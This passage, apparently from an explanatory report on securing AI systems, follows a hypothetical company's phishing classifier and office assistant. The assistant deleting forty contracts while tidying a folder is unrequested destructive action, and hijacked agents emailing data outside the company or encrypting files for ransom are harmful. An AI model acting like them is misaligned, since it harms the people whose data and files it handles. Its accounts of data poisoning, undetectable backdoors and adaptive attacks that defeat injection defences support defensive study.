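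People have to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is nervous about any system that expects its users to think about security policies. If the interpreter asks for approval too often, people will start approving everything. He mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Computing overhead depends heavily on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. The overhead was 29.6 times for FIDES, a similar defence that calls the planning model again at every step with the full history.

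### Successors to CaMeL in 2026

System B may one day pass work on to other agents, such as one that searches the company's databases and one that sends messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL isn't enough. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the applicants. The database agent and the coordinator both kept the hidden text away from their planning models. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats any request as trusted. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed it to an outside address.

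Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists whenever there is more than one agent, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and an agent can include a tool's output in a request to another agent. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a trusted message and a separate set of values, much like a parameterised query, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the message. No attack in their tests succeeded against it. On the maintenance benchmark, it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than separate CaMeLs.

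Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and then changes it to "not rich" if a customer's balance is below a threshold. If the balance is high, the program never makes the change, so CaMeL never labels the note as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the note and reveals that the customer is rich. CaMeL's planning model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text, which makes it hard for an attacker to get such a program written, but the model could still write one by accident.

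A second leak comes from retries. Each time CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt, the block can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Label tracking doesn't cover the code that starts new attempts, so an attacker who can trigger enough of them could learn the whole secret one answer at a time.

Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose label tracking they had proved correct with a computer-checked proof. On the banking tasks, the agent was about as useful as CaMeL without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Such a proof shows that the interpreter enforces its labels and policies, but the company could still write a policy that allows too much.

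Some mistakes are visible in a plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and checks them against the company's rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the violation and can try to repair the program. One of their example rules requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. A similar rule for deletions might have saved the forty contracts that System B deleted while tidying a folder. The check can catch such mistakes even when no attacker is involved. It can also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

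Agents that work through a screen are still hard to protect. Even a fixed plan has to allow for things that might appear on a web page, such as a cookie banner, and an attacker can fake one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, extra checks by other models could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary work.

### What training data can reveal

Suppose the provider fine-tunes System B's model on five years of the company's email, so that its drafts sound more like the company. The mail archive has strict file permissions, and nobody has bypassed them. But the model may have memorised parts of the archive, and every employee who uses System B can query the model.

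Better training won't necessarily remove this problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that a model sometimes has to memorise training examples to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. The company's safest option is to train only on material that every user may read. If it also needs the restricted mail, it can limit how much the model depends on any one email.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much the results of training can depend on any one record. The results must be almost equally likely with or without that record. DP-SGD, the most widely used way to achieve this in machine learning, caps each example's influence at every step of training and adds random noise.

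More exactly, let M be the training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that D contains one extra email. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the protection fails.

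This definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the results that would make an attacker answer yes, a particular email was in the training data. If the email was in the data, the probability of a yes is his *true-positive rate*. If it wasn't, the probability is his *false-positive rate*. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is close to zero. The table shows the largest share of the training emails that he could correctly identify:

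| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4.6 | About 100% |
| 19.61 | No useful limit |

At ε = 1, the attacker misses at least 97% of the emails in the training data. If half of the emails he asks about were in the data, his few positive answers are correct at most 73% of the time.

The guarantee weakens with repeated use. System A retrains every month, so a page that stays in its training data for a year goes through twelve rounds. If each round has ε = 1, adding the budgets gives a total of 12, which is far too high to give a useful limit in the table. More careful accounting can give a lower total. Similarly, if ten emails mention the same planned redundancy, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each email becomes ε = 10 for all ten together. The company should therefore ask what a supplier counts as one record.

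### Why measured leakage can be far below the limit

The last row of the table is a real case. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 census release. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit of more than three million, which has no effect because a probability cannot be greater than 1. Organisations often choose large values like this because smaller ones require more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

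An attack may fail despite a large ε, because the guarantee has to hold for the most unusual record in the least favourable dataset, even if the attacker already knows every other record. For DP-SGD, the standard calculation also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, of which there may be thousands, while an employee who queries System B sees only the finished model's answers. The calculation often overestimates the privacy loss even under its own assumptions. The actual leakage could therefore be small, but the company can't conclude this from ε = 19.61.

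To find out more, the company can run an *audit*. It invents some distinctive emails, known as *canaries*, adds half of them to the training data and keeps the other half out. It then attacks the finished model to see how well it can tell the two halves apart. If the attack identifies 5% of the canaries in the training data, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the formula gives

ε ≥ ln(5% / 1%) ≈ 1.6

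If the provider has proved that ε is at most 19.61, the true value is between 1.6 and 19.61. A better attack might raise the lower figure, and with only a few canaries the result could be due to luck. Vassilev and colleagues recommend using audits alongside the theoretical analysis, since an audit can reveal a leak but can't rule out a larger one.

Differential privacy protects individual training records, but not everything else the company may want to keep secret. It does not guarantee protection against copying the model, and several studies found that it failed to prevent property inference, which reveals general facts about the training data. It also does not protect the salary table that System B finds in a search, because the model reads that table while working and may never have trained on it.

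## Checking where training data and models come from

Suppose the company stops training System A itself and downloads a ready-made phishing classifier from a public website. Access rights on the company's own servers won't help if somebody tampered with the classifier before it arrived. Software teams have the same problem with free code libraries. They use hashes, signatures and bills of materials to check a file's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since, and they scan it for malicious code. The company can apply the same checks to models and datasets, but a model can pass them all and still contain a backdoor.

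### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the company records a model's hash when it tests the model, it can compute the hash again later to check whether even one weight has changed.

A hash on the download page gives less protection, because someone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash as well. A *digital signature* solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps one private and makes the other public:

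signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the buyer still needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an identity that the signer has proved by logging in. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the buyer's command includes the publisher's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it.

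Tools for signing models are fairly new. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced one that signs models of any format and size (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). That June, OpenSSF (2025), the open-source security foundation behind the project, released a specification for these signatures. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. The method also works on other files, and *From Model to Trust* (2025), a SciPy conference talk, extends it to datasets.

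A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, and some of the project's supporters overstate what verification shows. OpenSSF writes that organisations can use the specification to verify a model's "trustworthiness", but a phisher can validly sign his own backdoored classifier. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes verification as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, but an honest publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign a model with a backdoor he did not intend.

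In 2023, Google wrote that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, in which researchers uploaded a tampered language model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But it said signatures couldn't provide all the information someone might want about a model, so it also wanted to add SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built.

### Datasets that change after publication

A hash is easy to compute for one file, but many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Everyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images again, and by then some of the websites may have new owners.

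Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the cost of poisoning a dataset by buying expired domains that it links to. They checked every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. Earlier poisoning experiments had often needed only 0.01%. The attacker could have replaced the images but not their captions. As far as Carlini and colleagues knew, nobody had yet poisoned a dataset of this size.

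If the list includes a hash of each image, a downloader can reject any image that has changed since the maintainer collected it. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. However, an image also fails the check if its website has only resized or compressed it, so a user who rejects every image that fails loses good data.

Hashes don't protect against a second attack, which targets collections that copy Wikipedia at regular intervals. The copying program went through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given page and edit the page just before. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the false text would remain in the copy. The copy's hash would still be correct, because the false text was already there when the maintainer computed the hash. Carlini and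 colleagues suggested copying pages in random order, or delaying publication to include moderators' corrections.

The green-leaf attack on System A is similar, because the false reports come from employees' accounts. The company should still keep a hash of each month's training data and a record of who submitted each report. If analysts discover the leaf in June, they can use these records to identify which models were trained on reports from those accounts.

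### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, large language models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data.

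Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to leave its behaviour otherwise unchanged. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is high for unpredictable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size:

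| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. A developer who knows that 99.999% of a dataset is clean therefore has little assurance that the model is safe from the attack.

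The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and using a hundred times more clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. This is relevant to the plan to fine-tune System B's model on old email. However, the poisoned examples contained both the request and the answer, and a stranger who writes to the company controls only the incoming message. Someone with access to an employee's account can also write the reply.

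The result doesn't show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it during training, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. Their models were small by commercial standards. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

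They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Earlier studies differ on how long such backdoors last.

### Bills of materials for AI

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a common code library, because a company can then search its SBOMs to see which of its programs contain that library.

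In July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from several other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which describes what every SBOM should contain. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian co-publisher, notes that AI systems may need additional entries. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already proposed some in May, in its first guidance on the subject. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven groups of information: the SBOM itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, properties of the whole system, and performance.

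The G7 guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

If researchers find that criminals poisoned a certain dataset, the company could search its SBOMs and learn within minutes that System A's classifier was trained on it. Repairing the classifier is harder than replacing a code library, because the data's influence is spread through the weights. The company also relies on the supplier to list the data honestly. Even an accurate entry such as "Common Crawl, October 2025" covers more than two billion web addresses, and no one has checked what is on all of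 them.

### Scanning files for malicious code

Opening a model can be dangerous because some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 news report of 100 models on Hugging Face that executed malicious code.

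A file scanner checks a model file, without running it, for commands that don't belong there, such as one that opens a network connection. Formats that store only numbers avoid most of this problem. The company must also review any code that comes with the weights, since attackers can hide a backdoor in the code that defines a model's structure.

But a file scanner would miss the green-leaf backdoor, because it adds no commands. The backdoor is in the same weights that recognise phishing pages, and the scanner has no list of malicious weight values to compare them with. To find it, the company needs a tool that examines how the model behaves or looks for patterns in its weights.

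### Backdoors that no practical test can find

There are mathematical limits to what such a tool can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers a classifier h̃, which returns +1 to approve a loan and −1 to reject it, and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the firm can turn any application x into a nearly identical application x′, perhaps by altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that

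h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

It can then sell approvals to customers whom the bank would have rejected.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which also protect downloads. The firm adds a component that checks whether small details of the application contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the component reverses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the answer stands. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only submit applications can't feasibly find one on which the two versions differ, because that would require forging a signature. The backdoored classifier therefore does as well as the original on accuracy tests. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can look inside the model, where the extra component might be visible.

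Other backdoors stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors are possible in two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which combine many randomly chosen wave functions, and random networks with a single hidden layer. The proof for Fourier models assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for networks assumes the same about finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

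*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to any training method, if the developer then *obfuscates* the model by scrambling its program so that others can't work out how it functions. The proof also assumes that a powerful form of obfuscation exists. The result doesn't apply to models whose developers publish readable weights.

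Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume it may have a backdoor. This is sound advice, but their proofs only rule out a scanner that catches every backdoor, and a criminal may use a cruder backdoor that a scanner can catch. Buyers wouldn't need to detect backdoors if the supplier could prove that it carried out the training correctly. Because tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough for the attack, the buyer would also have to supply or verify those numbers. This could work when the buyer is paying only for computing power, but it is much harder when the supplier also chooses the training method.

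### How well detectors work

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran the largest series of tests on backdoor detectors described here. From 2020, its organisers trained many kinds of clean and backdoored models and tested research teams' detectors on models the teams hadn't seen. The main score was the *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

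The teams settled on two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights and is fast but works less well on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that reliably forces a particular output. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful, though it takes much more computation. Its best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers and 0.99 on detectors of Android malware, but only 0.71 on classifiers of network traffic. In the April 2024 round on language models, two teams scored 1.00.

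That perfect score depended on strong backdoors. In the test models, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later tried the four best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. All four had scored 1.00 before, and in the worst case the score fell almost to guessing. A phisher might be satisfied with an unreliable trigger because he can put up many pages. (On an earlier set of question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference.)

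Clean models also caused problems, because a detector can mistake an accidental shortcut for a backdoor. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Many detectors were also sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models. Despite the perfect scores in 2024, Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI didn't test models with more than seven billion parameters.

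*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer scanner from Microsoft that detects backdoored language models without needing to know the trigger or its effect. In tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary with context.

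A clean scan is useful evidence if the attacker didn't prepare for it. Suppose that 1% of the models on a website have backdoors, and that a scanner finds 88% of them and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

If attackers learn to evade the scanner so that it finds only 10% of backdoors, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is 0.9%, almost what it was before the scan. Attackers can adapt this quickly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

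### A check for a downloaded model

Before the company uses the downloaded phishing classifier, its security team could take these steps:

1. **Verify the signature.** The team gets the publisher's identity from a contract or another trusted source, not from the download page. A valid signature establishes that this publisher signed this exact file.
2. **Ask for the bill of materials.** It should name the training datasets, any earlier model that the publisher started from, and the code. This establishes what the publisher claims to have used, and the company can search it later.
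3. **Scan the files and load them on an isolated machine.** A clean scan shows that the files contain no malicious code that the scanner recognises. Isolation limits the damage if the scanner missed something.
4. **Test the classifier on the company's own pages.** These should be recent pages that the publisher is unlikely to have trained on. The test shows how accurate the classifier is on ordinary traffic, but it would reveal the green leaf only if some of the pages happened to contain one.
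5. **Run a backdoor detector.** The team should choose one that researchers have tested on similar models. A clean result makes the kinds of backdoor in those tests less likely.
6. **Record the hash and check it at every installation.** A match shows that the company is running the model it tested.

The company can't do most of this for System B, because the provider keeps the language model on its own servers. The company can ask for a bill of materials and test the assistant's behaviour, but it has to rely on the provider's word that the current model is the one it tested. The contract should therefore require the provider to tell the company about any change of model, so that the company can repeat its tests.

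## Testing a model's defences and repairing what fails

When the provider of System B announces a new model, the company has to repeat its tests and decide how much to trust a good result. For ordinary software, many companies pay for a *penetration test*, in which specialists attack the company's systems and report how far they got. After programmers repair a weakness, the testers can check the repair by trying the same attack again. Testers can attack a model too, but they get a different kind of result, and the weaknesses they find are harder to repair.

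### Break-ins and failure rates

A tester who types the right text into the faulty payroll page gets a list of salaries. One success proves that the weakness exists, and anyone can repeat the attack. Once the programmer corrects the query, the same text fails every time.

Suppose the tester sends System B an email with hidden instructions to send out the salary table. He does this 200 times, and System B sends the table 6 times. System B used access the company had given it, so the tester hasn't broken into anything. He has estimated a 3% success rate for this email, this version of the model and these settings.

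In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose that an attacker penetrates a system if he can make its model-driven behaviour violate an objective the system is supposed to meet, using only the access the threat model gives him. Breaking into a server still counts as penetration, but it is only one way of doing this.

Their test therefore starts with the objective. "System B should be trustworthy" is too vague to test, but "System B never sends payroll data outside the company" will do. The testers then work out which behaviours affect the objective (searches, drafts, sent messages) and how an outsider could influence them. They decide in advance what counts as a failure, run each scenario repeatedly, and report the number of trials and the success rate along with the model version and the tool permissions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues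 distinguish five outcomes, which for System B might look like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The planted email gets the salary table sent out in 6 of 200 trials |
| Conditional penetration | The email works, but only if System B can search the payroll folder |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The email changes the tone of a draft, which violates no objective |
| Non-security failure | System B deletes contracts that nobody mentioned, with no attacker involved |
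| No penetration observed | 200 trials of each scenario, and no success |

This is a useful way to separate an attack from an ordinary error, but the result depends on the objectives the company wrote down. A company with few or lax objectives will pass more easily than a careful one with the same assistant.

The difference from ordinary software is again one of degree. Some conventional exploits, such as those that depend on precise timing, also work only occasionally, and a conventional test that finds nothing doesn't prove that a system is secure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues likewise say that their own last outcome shows only that the tested scenarios didn't succeed under the stated assumptions. But a language model has far more scenarios to test, since every new wording of an email is potentially a different attack.

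### How a low failure rate adds up

If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A supplier's claim that its assistant resists 99% of attacks corresponds to the middle row. Whether that rate is good enough depends on how many emails an attacker can send before somebody notices.

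The same arithmetic determines how many trials a test needs. If the tester sends an email 300 times without success, he can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. A rate just below 1% would still give the stranger a chance of over 60% of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the tester needs nearly 6,000 trials without a single success.

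Retesting after a repair has the same problem. Suppose the company changes System B's instructions, and the email that used to work 3% of the time fails in all of the next 20 trials. This would happen more than half the time even if the change had done nothing. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 100 failures in a row.

Real attempts are often neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the AgentDojo benchmark to test agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. Repetition helped the attacker, but some attacks must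 have kept failing.

An average can also combine tasks that differ greatly in harm. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to send him the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at the tasks separately, because an attack like the second deserves attention even if it rarely works.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

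All of these calculations are for a fixed attack, but if a defence stops a stranger's email, the stranger can adapt the next one to get past that defence.

In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack already available in AgentDojo succeeded against the Claude agent 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining office tasks. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and team-chat settings that they had not been designed for. The model was the same in both measurements, so anyone relying on the 11% figure alone would have badly underestimated its vulnerability.

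Earlier defences for image classifiers had also failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen defences. Some defences had only *masked the gradient*, which hid the information that an attacker uses to calculate the best change but did not make the model harder to fool. Attackers replaced the missing information with an approximation. The developers of the thirteen defences had tested them with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak.

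Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that defences for language models had the same weakness. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how well each one worked and used the best to propose better ones. The programs used gradients, reinforcement learning (training a language model to write attacks by rewarding the successful ones) or evolutionary search. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

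| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective text | Over 95% for all three defences |
| Training on known attacks | Trains the model to resist a collection of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filters | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
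| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test to see whether the text has taken over the model | 95% for one. The other protected no better than having no defence |

Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's standard attacks, and one of the trained models had let through 2%. In a subset of cases that both humans and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the humans in all of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans because it counts the combined efforts of many people but only one program.

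Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters had access to their confidence scores. Few strangers who email the company will have either. The results therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how often they would fail in use. None of the twelve defences was a design like CaMeL, which limits what a fooled model can do, so the results don't apply to designs of that kind. Five of the researchers had helped to create CaMeL.

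### Weaker attackers and newer models

An attacker with fewer resources can still do a lot of damage. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) presents a benchmark whose attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, not which defence the agent uses or whether it has one. NIST's taxonomy counts adaptive attacks as white-box, so this attacker doesn't fit its definition well. In each round, a language model uses the scores of earlier attempts to guess what kind of defence is active and writes one new attack. After a few rounds, the program keeps the best attack.

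Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models with adaptive attacks. PIGuard, the filter that best resisted Nasr and colleagues' attacks, blocked every standard attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Four other defences also kept the success rate of standard attacks on that agent close to zero, but only one of those four, Progent, did the same against adaptive attacks. Progent restricts the tools an agent may use instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences either were insecure or made the agent much less useful.

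Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told System B to follow whatever instructions it found in the material, such as an email, than when the user named the action, even if System B still had to take the details from the email. A company that tests only precise requests will therefore underestimate its risk, because busy people tend to give vague ones.

The largest test with human attackers was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates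 from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are not forecasts for System B. Unlike a stranger, the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each attack had only one turn of the conversation in which to work. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, co-wrote the paper, although the contestants saw the models only under random names. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

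Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. But successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the average 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Contestants chose where to spend their effort, which may explain part of the gap. For a company, whether its own use of the model resembles one of those 13 scenarios matters more than the model's 0.5% average.

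After the competition, the organisers took attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on the others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this pattern, but CAISI staff co-wrote the study, so this is not independent confirmation. Attacks that have only beaten weak models are a poor test of a strong one, so a company reusing someone else's attacks should ask which models they succeeded against.

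Since the result depends so heavily on effort, a success rate means little without the number of attempts. *AutoPI* (2026), a later study of automated attacks, sets the rule that testers should use a well-resourced attacker and state how many attempts the attacker had. The company could ask its provider to do the same. It should also test the exact version it will use, because developers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful when quantised by a common method.

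### Why there is no faulty line to patch

If the tests show that small changes to a phishing page get it past System A, nobody can find the line that caused the problem the way the programmer could on the payroll page. A simplified version of System A shows why.

Let this version describe each page by 10,000 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀₀. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, w·x. If the score exceeds a threshold, it blocks the page. A phisher who may change every number by at most ε lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score down. The total shift is

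ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|)

If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is also 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A page that scored 0.8 above the threshold now passes, although each change moved the score only slightly.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about equally large, random changes typically shift the score by only about 0.01, a hundred times less than the phisher's changes. This helps explain why a model can withstand heavy noise and still fail against a much smaller change calculated to shift its score.

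No single weight is at fault. If an engineer sets the 100 largest weights, each 0.05 in size, to zero, the phisher's maximum shift falls only from 1 to 0.95, and the model loses its 100 most informative signals. Halving all the weights and the threshold would halve the shift, but it would also halve the distance between the phishing page and the threshold, so the page would still pass.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper on image classifiers, used this argument to show that many small changes can add up to a large one. It suggested that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models when the input changes only slightly. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people don't perceive. If so, the weakness and the accuracy come partly from the same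 weights, and removing the weakness also reduces accuracy.

The example exaggerates what a real phisher can do, because he can't adjust 10,000 measurements of a page independently and keep the page convincing. But the engineer's difficulty doesn't depend on the phisher having that much control.

### Retraining instead of patching

The usual repair is to add the pages that got through to the training data, with the correct label, and train System A again. This differs from a software patch in several ways:

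| | Patching the payroll page | Retraining System A |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One line of code | Potentially every weight |
| Effect elsewhere | Usually limited to functions that use the line | Any page may get a different score |
| Evidence that it worked | The old attack fails every time | A new estimate of how often attacks succeed |
| Similar attacks | A parameterised query stops them all | Some stop working, and others may start |

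The side effects of a repair can be large even when the new model behaves almost identically to the old one. If the two agree on 99.9% of a million pages, they still differ on a thousand, and some of those differences will be new mistakes. The team therefore has to repeat its accuracy tests as well as the attack.

A hand-written rule can block one known page within minutes while the company waits for the new model. For System B, the company can remove access to a folder just as quickly. Developers can often properly patch the software around a model even when they can't patch the model itself.

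Poisoned training data requires a different kind of retraining, in which the team removes examples. With the green leaf, it would remove the phisher's false reports and retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on them. The hard part is finding every false report. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method of cleaning data that tests each example and discards it if adding it makes the model less accurate. This works against an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. It would probably miss the green leaf, because training on a page with a leaf in the corner has almost no effect on accuracy for pages without one.

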